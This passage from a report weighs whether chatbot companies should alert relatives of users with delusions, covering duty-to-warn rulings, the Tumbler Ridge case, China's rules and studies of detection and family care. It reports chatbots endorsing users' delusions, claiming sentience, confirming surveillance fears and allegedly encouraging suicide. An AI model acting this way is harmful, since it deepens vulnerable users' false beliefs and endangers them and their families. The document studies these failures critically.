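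Goldstein had treated Colello for about four years and could judge the father's account against what he already knew. A chatbot company that receives such a message may not be able to tell whether the sender is the user's father. The ruling supports taking relatives' reports seriously, but it gives the father no right to learn anything in return.

The Supreme Court of Washington widened the duty in Volk v. DeMeerleer (2016). A psychiatric outpatient had killed his former fiancée, one of her sons, and himself. During years of treatment he had spoken of suicidal and homicidal thoughts but had not named either victim as a target. The court held that a psychiatrist's duty can extend to any foreseeable victim, a much broader rule than California's in Thompson.

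In 2018 the Supreme Court of California held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during classes and related activities. The case involved a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had heard voices and believed that other students were insulting him. The university knew about his symptoms and had arranged treatment before he stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory in October 2009.

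### Delusions without a threat

The Los Angeles case is the most similar of these to the problem facing chatbot companies, because people around the student could see that he was losing touch with reality. Even there, the duty concerned violence, and the university owed it to the classmate he stabbed. None of the cases requires anyone to tell a family simply because an adult has delusions. The sleepless man's belief that his brother has bugged his flat would not trigger any of these duties until he threatened someone or seemed likely to harm himself.

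Most of the rulings also protect a possible victim and give relatives, at most, the role of passing on a warning. Eisel is the exception, as it may require a counsellor to tell a father about a danger to his own child. The reasons for that ruling no longer apply once the child is an adult, because a parent then loses the legal power to keep the child at home.

Supporters of telling relatives can draw more on the reasoning in these cases than on the results. Courts have accepted that confidentiality has limits, that a warning needs less certainty than detention, and that a person's denial is not always conclusive. They have also recognised new special relationships when they thought a danger justified it. A court could do the same for chatbot companies, but it would be making new law.

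### Lior's narrow duty

Lior, who teaches at Drexel University, wants courts to recognise a limited duty of this kind. It would apply to conversations that a company's software has already flagged as dangerous. The company might have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact. Lior would consider extending the duty to cover self-harm as well as violence. The company would then warn the authorities or designated family members, depending on the user's age and circumstances.

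This view is attractive partly because it is legally convenient. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies claim that the chatbot is a defective product, but Benjamin Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have usually treated software as a service. The duty Lior proposes would avoid that dispute. As in an ordinary negligence case, a court would ask whether the company acted reasonably once it had enough warning, and would not need to work out why the model said what it did.

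Lior also argues that the duty would be easier to impose on a company than on a therapist, because users have weaker rights to confidentiality than patients do. That is true under current law, but it is a poor reason to disclose more. Many users confide in a chatbot as if it were a therapist, and a needless call to a husband does as much harm whether or not a statute protected the conversation.

Lior concedes several obstacles. Like Diab, Lior doubts that moderators could predict violence and expects many false alarms, especially since a company holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than any therapist hears. A broad duty could also encourage surveillance that governments could misuse. Often there would be no identifiable person to warn. When only the user is in danger, the company may not know whom to tell, so Lior suggests that adults might name an emergency contact.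 With that addition, the proposal is largely the same as the view that companies should notify only people the user has chosen.

A company could also avoid the duty by not checking users for delusions. If it becomes liable for what its software flags, it has a reason to flag less. Lior expects courts to reject this wilful blindness now that the harms are well known. Courts seem likely to do so when a company switches off a working detection system, but they would find it harder to fault a company that never built one, since no law requires it to.

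### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers debated whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and younger stepbrother dead at home. She then killed five pupils and a teacher at a school, and died herself. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded and that her ChatGPT conversations had included graphic descriptions of mass violence.

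Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules then required for a referral. The company had since loosened those rules with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. It now accepted that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new rules.

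Closing her account did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she had a second one. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found the second account only after the police released her name. A ban also stops the company from seeing whether a person is getting worse, at least on the banned account. A referral would have given the information to someone who could visit her. That might not have been enough either, since the police in Berkeley had Poddar in custody and let him go.

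The published debate has been about the police, but Van Rootselaar lived with her mother, who might have been able to get help or deal with the guns. Her mother was also in danger, so a call from OpenAI would have warned a victim as well as notified a relative. We can't know whether it would have saved her, and a clumsy call might have started a confrontation at home.

The same overlap appears in a lawsuit over a killing in Connecticut. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) say the suit claims that ChatGPT encouraged the conspiratorial delusions that led a man to kill his mother and himself. A user's delusion about a relative is one of the stronger reasons to warn that relative, but also a reason not to assume that the relative is the right person to calm the user down.

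The procedure OpenAI published in April 2026 does not include such a call to an adult user's relatives. People outside the company cannot tell whether its new threshold for police referrals is better than the old one or just lower unless they know how many of the users it has referred were dangerous.

### The lawsuits over silence

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and surviving teachers and pupils filed 30 more by early September. The later plaintiffs accuse the company of giving the killer "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to alert the police. Dupré reported that OpenAI by then faced more than 50 lawsuits alleging that heavy use of ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, injury or death.

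In the Florida State University case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance over Tumbler Ridge than in other cases, because its staff had read the conversations and debated what to do. But the argument about duty does not depend on what the company knew. Under the reasoning in Nally, even a defendant who foresaw the harm is not liable unless it had a special relationship with the person, so plaintiffs will have to persuade a court that providing a chatbot creates one. Doe faces a similar problem in her lawsuit against OpenAI, though she had at least written to the company herself.

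Gavalas v. Google is closer to the situation of a worried relative. In March 2026 a father sued over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas, who had formed what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Google's chatbot, Gemini. The father alleges that Gemini encouraged Jonathan to kill himself so that the two could be together. In Lior's account of the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but Google never restricted or suspended it. Jonathan had uploaded pictures of knives and a video in which he cried and told Gemini that he loved it.

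Lior thinks that so many flags could support a duty to protect the user. The 38 flags were automatic marks for "sensitive content", and they would be stronger evidence if someone at Google had read them and judged that he might die. Even then, the legal case for a duty to tell his father would be weak. In Bellah, a psychiatrist who had written down that his patient was disposed to suicide had no duty to tell her parents, and Google was not treating anyone. Google could have restricted the account or changed Gemini's replies without disclosing anything, so a court might fault it for doing neither and never decide whether it should have told the father.

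California's legislature also has not required companies to call relatives. In October 2025 the governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires companies to refer users to suicide-prevention resources when there is a danger of self-harm, but leaves users to decide whether anyone else finds out. Singer and Sheehan explain that the law relies mainly on transparency and on users' right to sue.

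### China's Interim Measures

China has gone further with its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which came into force on 15 July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a company that detects a life-threatening situation must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and it does not have to ask the user first.

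The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions and virtual partners. They exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

The exclusions could leave out many of the people this debate is about. Most reported cases of AI-associated delusions began with everyday use of a chatbot, and the man in Østergaard's report started by using one for his master's thesis. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps to draft technical standards, has proposed applying a test to the conversation instead of the product. As Singer and Sheehan describe it, an exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's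 emotions, it uses the results in its replies, and it writes in a consistently empathetic style. A thesis assistant might then come under the rules if it became a confidant.

Latham & Watkins' summary gives two examples of a life-threatening situation: an intention to self-harm or commit suicide and, less obviously, major property loss. People with grandiose delusions sometimes spend their savings on an invention or a mission, so the property loss trigger could apply to them before they talk about dying. Losing money does not show that someone is delusional, though, since the user may be a victim of fraud. This trigger also fits the sleepless man badly, because his emergency contact will not be told anything if he doesn't spend money or threaten anyone.

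The regulators changed the rules about contacts after publishing a draft in late December 2025. The draft required only minors and elderly people to provide a guardian or emergency contact when registering, and it required companies to contact that person if the user clearly raised self-harm. According to Latham & Watkins' summary of the final text, the service agreement must require users to provide their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The summary includes no age limit, so adults may also have to name someone, though they can choose whom. The Chinese system therefore combines choosing a contact in advance with telling someone without consent.

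The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. That risk would be greater for someone with a persecutory delusion, who may already suspect that people are reading his messages and would have that suspicion confirmed. Latham & Watkins lists no human takeover among the final obligations. It describes calming replies and encouragement to seek help for users showing extreme emotions, and contact with the guardian or emergency contact in the gravest cases.

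Daum's objection also applies to the phone call, though less strongly. A sister who calls may frighten a man who had confided only in the chatbot, but he knows her and can talk to her again the next day.

The fines are small. Where other laws set no penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000. If the violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Regulators can also bar a company from registering new users or order it to stop providing the service, which would matter much more to a large company. A company that is unsure whether a user is in danger therefore has a good reason to call the contact. The Measures restrict sharing users' conversations with third parties, but the summary lists no specific penalty for calling a family by mistake.

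## Can a system tell when someone is losing touch with reality?

Software has to pick out the sleepless man from millions of other users, using only text and timestamps, before anyone at the company can decide whether to call his mother. It also has to avoid flagging novelists, religious believers, people who are role-playing, and people who correctly believe that a brother has bugged their flat.

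### What a detector looks for

A detector for delusions would look for themes of persecution, a grand mission or discovery, or secret messages in ordinary things such as number plates, and could also look for changes in behaviour, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from friends. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) describes software that labels the belief, the emotion and the behaviour separately. In one example the researchers gave the software, a person says "I know they are monitoring my email" and adds that they feel afraid all the time. The researchers' answer for this example is a persecutory delusion with moderate fear. But many employers do monitor email, and the example doesn't show whether this person's employer does.

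A delusion differs from a mistake in how the person responds to contrary evidence, which a single message rarely shows. "My brother has bugged my flat" could be a delusion, a correct guess, a joke or a line from a thriller.

Accounts of real abuse can look especially similar to delusions. Suppose a woman's former husband has hidden a tracker in her car. She might write that he always knows where she has been, that her friends think she is imagining it, and that she has stopped sleeping and going out. Her account would be true, but it would also match a detector's description of persecution, fear, sleeplessness and withdrawal.

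Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, tried to define delusional messages narrowly enough to exclude the most common false alarms. Their software marks a user's message as delusional only if the user seems to sincerely believe something impossible or extremely implausible. It should ignore fiction, jokes, most sexual role-play, and widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions.

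These exclusions are sensible, but they can delay or prevent detection. One person in the study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Software that ignored everything in a story would have detected this late. The definition might also miss the sleepless man, because people do occasionally bug a brother's flat. It works much better for someone who claims to have invented faster-than-light travel than for someone with an ordinary but mistaken suspicion.

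### Why weeks tell more than messages

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatry researcher at King's College London, argues that the danger usually builds up over days or weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes how a user may sleep less, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot, even if no single message looks unsafe.

A longer record lets the software compare a person with his own past. In the first week, the sleepless man might ask whether a phone can record while it is switched off. In the third, he asks how his brother could have known about a meeting. By the sixth, he writes about nothing else, mostly between midnight and five. A journalist might send the first message, and someone annoyed with his brother might send the second. The change over the six weeks is more informative than either message alone, and so are his replies each time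 the chatbot suggested an innocent explanation.

To follow this change, the company would have to keep his messages and the times he sent them, or at least a running summary, and connect them across conversations. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but one person had 984 conversations. Software that read each conversation separately would usually miss most of what was happening. The record would also have gaps if he deleted his chats, opened a second account or switched to another company's chatbot.

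Privacy protections make detection harder. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one transcript at a time, so they could not see whether a user had changed since the previous month. Removing this limit for everybody would strengthen the privacy objection to scanning, but removing it only for people who had requested this, for example in a digital advance statement, would be easier to justify.

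### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore's team, based mainly at Stanford University, collected the chatbot logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some of them answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers used one of Google's Gemini models to label them. The model scored each message from 0 to 10 for each relevant behaviour on a list of 28, using the three previous messages as context.

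The software found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It flagged 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient. These figures can't be applied to ordinary users, because the participants had come forward to report harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Many of the participants also gave interviews for the Stanford study by Yang and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

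The 15.5% figure is still useful to anyone building a detector. Even in these severe cases, the software found no delusional thinking in about five of every six user messages, so a reviewer who opened a message at random would probably have seen nothing wrong.

To check the labels, the researchers had three people judge each of 560 messages. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The software agreed with the majority judgment nearly as well (0.57) as the people agreed with one another (0.61).

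But the software had already picked out half of those messages. Among the 280 that the researchers chose at random, it applied 49 labels, and the people agreed with only 19 of them (39%). That figure covers all 28 behaviours. The test used just 20 messages for delusional thinking by the user. The software flagged 12, the people agreed with eight of those flags, and it missed two other messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives matching figures, apparently from the same test, and attributes the human raters' disagreements to the ambiguity of the task.

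In these tests, the researchers counted a label as correct if most raters accepted it. They had no official diagnoses to compare the labels with, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the software could identify psychosis. Moore and colleagues do not claim that it can, and they recommend using it only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

### Replying well is a different skill

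Most tests in this area measure what a chatbot says to a deluded user. They are highly relevant to the view that companies should improve replies and notify nobody. They provide much less evidence about whether a company could safely notify a relative, because a chatbot can reply well without working out anything about the user. For example, a chatbot that tells everyone who asks that it is not conscious will give the right answer to both a person with a delusion about AI and a curious student.

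*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbot replies using 589 excerpts from the Stanford logs. The excerpts come from 18 of the users, and most are about 20 messages long. After each user message, a newer chatbot wrote the next reply. Software then checked the replies for 16 behaviours. Four of the behaviours form a "delusional" group, which includes endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient.

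The original chatbots showed behaviour from this group in 86.2% of the replies tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 in about 70%. The researchers chose passages because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so the improvement looks larger than it would across ordinary conversations. Longer conversation histories made some behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

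Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, also found that concerning replies became more common as conversations went on, using 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. The increase was steepest when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. None of this shows whether the chatbots detected that anything was wrong with the user.

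*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that. It used 4,200 simulated conversations between six models and 30 fictional users, who were based on 40 real cases. Each user had two versions. Both became increasingly distressed, but only one was deluded, so any difference in the replies should come mainly from the delusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model, did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models did so in 53% to 61%. When asked to rate the user's distress, the models detected it about equally well whether or not the user was also deluded, but some then failed to respond properly. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, OLMo-3-7B, a small model, pointed the user towards help in 37.2% of its replies if the user was only distressed,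 but in 8.3% if the user was also deluded.

### A direct test of recognition

Aquilina and colleagues also asked the four downloadable models whether the user held delusional beliefs, which a company would need to know before telling a relative. The results varied widely.

| Model | Messages without a delusion wrongly flagged | Messages with a delusion missed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 80% |
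| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 9% |

The model with the fewest false alarms missed most of the delusions, and the model that caught the most delusions also flagged most of the people who had none. One of its mistakes involved a fictional woman of 50 whose mother was in hospital. She wanted to try burning sage and using lavender oil, and she felt that the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. The model classified this as a "spiritual-messianic" delusion and questioned her about why she thought so. A real woman in her position might have been hurt, and notifying the sister she was arguing with would have made matters worse.

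The test was limited to simulated users whose delusions concerned a sentient AI, emotional dependence on a chatbot or a spiritual mission. None had a persecutory delusion like the sleepless man's. Two raters with training in clinical psychology did not always see a delusion where the researchers had intended one (kappa with the intended labels was 0.57). The researchers did not give the recognition test to GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which had replied much better. The best current models may recognise delusions far more reliably than these four, but good replies alone do not prove it.

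### How many users are affected

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which reported that about 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, cited the first figure alongside ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. That percentage of users is about 560,000 people a week.

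That number could be badly wrong in either direction. It counts people whose messages showed possible signs, but nobody examined the people themselves. It leaves out anyone who hid their beliefs from the chatbot, and it may include novelists whose messages were fiction. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, because the signs are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect.

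OpenAI also gave no error rates for its detection. If its software had wrongly flagged just 1% of the people who were well, it would have marked more than 1% of all users, about fifteen times the 0.07% that OpenAI published. So either the software made far fewer false alarms or OpenAI corrected the count afterwards. Either way, we cannot tell how many of the 0.07% were really psychotic or manic.

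The Claude study produced an almost identical figure, but only by coincidence. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. This is a share of conversations, not people, and it mostly describes what the chatbot did. A conversation could qualify because Claude confirmed a delusion or because it gave fabricated information to someone who was mentally well.

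About one conversation in 300 in that study also showed signs of severe vulnerability, but this included people in any acute crisis, most of whom presumably had no delusions. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had acted on it by sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. The researchers consider this figure a lower bound, because people often act after the conversation has ended.

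The study also describes conversations in which Claude confirmed that somebody was stalking or spying on the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These users often asked "am I crazy?" People with failing insight ask that, but so do people whose partners keep telling them they are imagining things. The transcripts could not show whether anyone was really following a particular user.

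### A million users

The judges in Thompson worried that a test for something rare would flag mostly harmless people, and detectors for delusions have the same problem. OpenAI compares its detection, in a footnote, with a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The calculation depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of affected people it flags) and its specificity (the share of unaffected people it does not flag).

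The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's software. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 0.07% of them, or 700, are losing touch with reality. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of the 700. If it also has 99% specificity, it wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 people, or about 9,990. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 630 out of roughly 10,600, or about 6%.

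| Detector and review | True flags | False flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% specificity, no review | 630 | about 9,990 | 6% |
| 99.9% specificity, no review | 630 | about 1,000 | 39% |
| 99% specificity, then review | 504 | about 500 | 50% |
| 99.9% specificity, then review | 504 | about 50 | 91% |

The last two rows assume that human reviewers keep 80% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. With the weaker detector, they would read about 10,600 cases to find 504 people, and half of the people whose flags they kept would be well. They would also reject 126 correct flags, and the software would already have missed another 70 people.

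The share of flags that are right depends just as heavily on how common the problem is. Without any review, about 39% of the first detector's flags would be right if ten times as many people were affected, and fewer than 1% if a tenth as many were. Nobody knows whether the 0.07% estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten, so a company could not use it to calculate its own false-alarm rate. It would have to follow up a sample of flagged users, with their agreement, to find out how many were ill.

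A detector's specificity across all users could be well above 99%. Qwen3-30B and the two Llama models fell short of 99% in *Lost in Delusion*, but the people they should not have flagged were all distressed. Most real users are asking about things like spreadsheets or dinner, and should be easy for a detector to rule out. The remaining false positives would fall mostly on people who are grieving, devout, writing fiction or living with someone who really is watching them.

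False flags also accumulate. If the first detector ran every week and made mistakes about different people each time, it would wrongly flag around 40% of the million users within a year. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the total would be smaller, but a devout woman could be wrongly flagged every week.

### What human reviewers can add

OpenAI has people check each case before it alerts a Trusted Contact, and a company looking for delusions would presumably do the same. Reviewers can remove some errors. In the Stanford logs, two researchers read every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. A reviewer who reads the earlier messages may find that a threat comes from a novel, or that the user is quoting someone else.

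Delusions are harder to judge than threats. When three members of the Stanford team judged the 20 test messages for delusional thinking, they all agreed on only 13, even though they had helped write the definitions and their colleagues included a psychiatrist. A contractor with a few minutes for each case may well do worse.

Hiring clinicians would help less than one might expect, because they often disagree with one another. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were, and the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was just 0.41. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its own clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Both groups were judging the chatbot's replies. Judging the user's state of mind from the same text seems at least as hard, because the clinician can't ask the user questions.

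Morrin thinks that nobody can reliably tell from a transcript whether someone is losing touch with reality. Two people may write much the same thing while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while others whose thinking is very disordered may be no danger to anyone. A psychiatrist deals with this by asking questions, and a chatbot could ask some of them too, such as how sure the user is, what would change their mind and how long they slept last night. Honest answers would give a reviewer more to go on.

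Reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as the software because they read the same words. If the software flags the woman with the tracker in her car as paranoid, a tired reviewer may agree. The assumption that reviewers reject 95% of false flags is therefore probably optimistic for the cases that most resemble delusions.

A report from a relative can fill some of these gaps, and it can also make a detector's flags more likely to be right. Suppose that relatives write in about 1,000 users, and that 200 of those users are losing touch with reality. A much worse detector, which caught 90% of those 200 and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 800, would flag 180 people correctly and 80 wrongly. About 69% of its flags would be right, even before human review. The figure of 200 is invented, and the true number would be lower if many of the reports came from people with a grudge. A company could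 get this benefit without searching everyone else's conversations for delusions.

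## Does involving relatives help the person?

Suppose the software and the reviewer are both right about the sleepless man, and the company writes to his mother. The message helps him only if she can do something useful with it. Psychiatrists have studied families and psychosis since the 1950s, mainly in people with schizophrenia. They have good evidence that relatives can help people stay well, and some evidence that living with certain relatives makes a relapse more likely. But the programmes they tested used trained staff and usually lasted for months, whereas the mother would get only a one-line alert.

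### Who starts the search for help

Psychosis usually begins between the ages of 15 and 25, when most people still live with their families, according to *Digital Health Interventions for Informal Family Caregivers of People With First-Episode Psychosis*. Relatives are therefore well placed to get help. *Pathways to mental health services for young people*, a systematic review, covers a Basel clinic for early psychosis where 46% of patients had turned first to family or friends, 14% to a private psychiatrist and 12% to a family doctor. In a Vancouver study, relatives and friends were the most common contact, at 52%.

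Across the whole review, though, family doctors were the most common first contact in 14 of 29 studies, and family or friends in only two. These counts probably understate what families do, because 26 of the studies counted only contacts with professionals. If a father persuaded his son to see a doctor and drove him there, those studies would record only the doctor. Two studies of all mental illnesses, in Addis Ababa and Dhaka, found that 70% of patients had sought care on their family's advice.

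Families often notice a change without understanding it. In *Pathways to Care*, a study of psychosis in Karachi, relatives noticed the first change in almost half the cases. *Exploring attachment, trauma, and cannabis use in psychotic disorders* reports interviews with 17 Canadian patients and nine relatives, who often recalled being confused by the early signs or misreading them. *We need to talk*, a study of young men at high risk of psychosis, cites earlier research in which social withdrawal was the main reason families missed the symptoms. A man who spends every evening alone with a chatbot is similarly withdrawn. A notice from the AI system could help most when a mother has been blaming her son's behaviour on a break-up or a bad job.

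But it could shorten only part of the delay. Ten of the psychosis studies in the pathways review measured the time before anyone asked for help separately from the time between asking and getting treatment. The wait after asking was longer in six studies, the wait before asking was longer in three, and one found an even split. Patients in the review had an average of about three contacts before reaching the service they needed. The sleepless man's mother might ring his doctor the same evening and still wait weeks for an appointment.

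### What delay does to recovery

People who wait longer for psychosis treatment tend to do worse. *The clinical significance of duration of untreated psychosis* (2020) combined 13 meta-analyses covering 25,657 patients. A four-week delay predicted symptoms at follow-up that were over 20% more severe than after a one-week delay. If the delay itself causes the difference, a notice to relatives that brings treatment forward by three weeks could help the person considerably.

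*"Short" versus "long" duration of untreated psychosis in people with first-episode psychosis* (2025) pooled 34 studies with 6,425 patients. The average delay before treatment was about ten weeks in the "short" groups and 59 weeks in the "long" groups. The odds of remission in the long groups were 0.40 times those in the short groups. If half the patients with a short delay reached remission, about 29% of those with a long delay would. The odds of a suicide attempt were twice as high in the long groups.

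However, the same meta-analysis does not show whether delay causes these outcomes. An illness that develops slowly over two years is easy to miss and may also be harder to treat. If so, finding it earlier would help less than the figures suggest. It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to AI-associated delusions, some of which may be brief. The man in Østergaard's report was well and working full time seven months after he left hospital.

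### Family programmes and relapse

The strongest evidence for involving relatives comes from family interventions, in which trained staff meet the family, usually with the patient present. They explain the illness, plan for a crisis and often help the family practise solving problems without arguing. In a meta-analysis of 12 studies described in *Understanding long-acting injectables in the context of treatment planning for schizophrenia*, 28% of patients relapsed with a family intervention, compared with 49% under usual care.

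Rodolico, Bighelli and colleagues (2022), in *Family interventions for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, compared 11 types of programme using 90 randomised trials with 10,340 participants. Nearly all the programmes reduced relapse over 12 months. Family psychoeducation, which teaches relatives about the illness, did best when staff offered it without extra skills training, with an odds ratio of 0.18 compared with usual care. The weakest programme with a clear effect had an odds ratio of 0.63. If 40% of patients relapsed under usual care, about 11% would relapse with the first programme and 30% with the second. The researchers' confidence in the estimates ranged from moderate to very low.

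Crisis-focused programmes and psychoeducation lasting two sessions or fewer had no statistically significant effect. These are the programmes most similar to a company notifying relatives, and even they involved a professional talking to the family. *Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia* likewise reports that longer programmes had larger effects. The lack of a significant effect in a few small trials doesn't prove that brief contact is useless, but the odds ratio of 0.18 is not a good argument for an alert.

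The patients in these trials also differed from most of the people a chatbot company would worry about. They already had a diagnosis, and Rodolico and colleagues left out trials in which every patient was acutely ill. *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis?* (Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo, 2017) reports less consistent results for people in the early stages of psychosis. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI-associated delusions were in their first episode.

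Ordinary clinics may also find it hard to match the trials. *Effectiveness of implementing family involvement on patient outcomes* (Norheim, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 mental health units in Norway. Some units got training and support to offer relatives conversations, seminars, a crisis plan and, where possible, nine to twelve months of psychoeducation. After a year, patients' relationships, the main outcome, were not significantly better among the 135 patients in those units than among the 96 in the other units. But the first group reported less criticism from relatives, and clinicians rated their overall functioning as better. Pandemic restrictions disrupted much of the programme, so this was not a fair test of what it could achieve.

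All of those patients had agreed to let a clinician contact a relative. The sleepless man has not, so his mother's involvement might feel very different to him.

Prien, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Next of kin involvement in mental health care services*, examined 50 reviews of ways to involve relatives and friends. Most of the reported effects were positive, both for patients and for the people supporting them. But the researchers drew only limited conclusions about how well these programmes work, and only eight of the reviews met all their quality criteria. They also found that mental health services seldom put the programmes into practice, so a company that alerts a relative can't assume that a local clinic will offer the kind of help that did well in the trials.

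### Critical households

In the late 1950s, George Brown and his colleagues in London studied whether going home to a spouse or parents kept patients with schizophrenia well after they left hospital. According to *Measuring emotions*, patients who went to live with their families relapsed more often than those who lived independently.

This led to research on "expressed emotion", a measure of how relatives behave towards a patient. A household scores high if relatives are very critical, hostile or emotionally over-involved. A father who tells his son every morning that he is lazy would raise the score, as would a mother who cannot let her adult daughter go to the shops alone. NeuRA, an Australian research institute, summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of 34 studies with 1,982 participants. In it, patients in households with high expressed emotion were about twice as likely to relapse.

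It isn't clear whether criticism from relatives makes the illness worse or the illness provokes the criticism. A person who shouts at night and accuses his parents of poisoning him will probably hear more criticism than one who is quietly recovering. Still, family programmes try to replace criticism with tolerance and problem-solving, and their success suggests that relatives' behaviour does have some effect. Warmth from relatives is also associated with fewer relapses, so the link between criticism and relapse doesn't justify keeping families away altogether.

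Researchers also based the measure largely on white British families. *Expressed emotion in the South Asian diaspora living in the UK* cites a meta-analysis in which over-involvement did not lead to the same bad outcomes in every culture, so a reviewer at a chatbot company should be slow to decide that a mother who calls her son four times a day is a danger to him. The link between expressed emotion and relapse may also be weaker for mania, which features in several reports of AI-associated delusions. In one study described in *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder* (2026), high expressed emotion predicted new episodes of depression but not of mania.

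Notifying a relative could make a tense household worse. A husband who has complained for months about his wife's chatbot might take the notice as proof that he was right, and start checking her phone or mocking her beliefs. A company has almost no way to know whether it is writing to him or to someone who will listen and take care of her. A family clinic would learn about the conflict in the first meeting and could help the couple work on it.

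### When the relative is part of the delusion

Most people with psychosis never seriously injure anyone. When someone does, the victim is often a relative or partner, partly because relatives and partners spend the most time with the person and may argue with them about medication, money or sleep. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that people have linked AI-associated delusions to physical violence, domestic abuse and stalking, some of which arose from romantic or paranoid beliefs.

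Relatives can also be part of the delusion. A man who thinks he is under surveillance may suspect a relative he lives with of telling his enemies what he does at home, and the chatbot may agree with him. In the case of the Utah mother who complained to the Federal Trade Commission, ChatGPT allegedly told her son that his parents were dangerous.

A notice can seem to confirm a belief of this kind. Suppose the sleepless man has told only the chatbot about his brother and the bugged flat. The next morning his mother rings, sounding frightened, and asks whether he is worried about being watched. He will reasonably, and correctly, conclude that someone has been reading his private messages and reporting to his family. His mother would then struggle to persuade him that his other suspicions were false, and if he asked the chatbot about her call, it might help him connect the call to the bugged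 flat.

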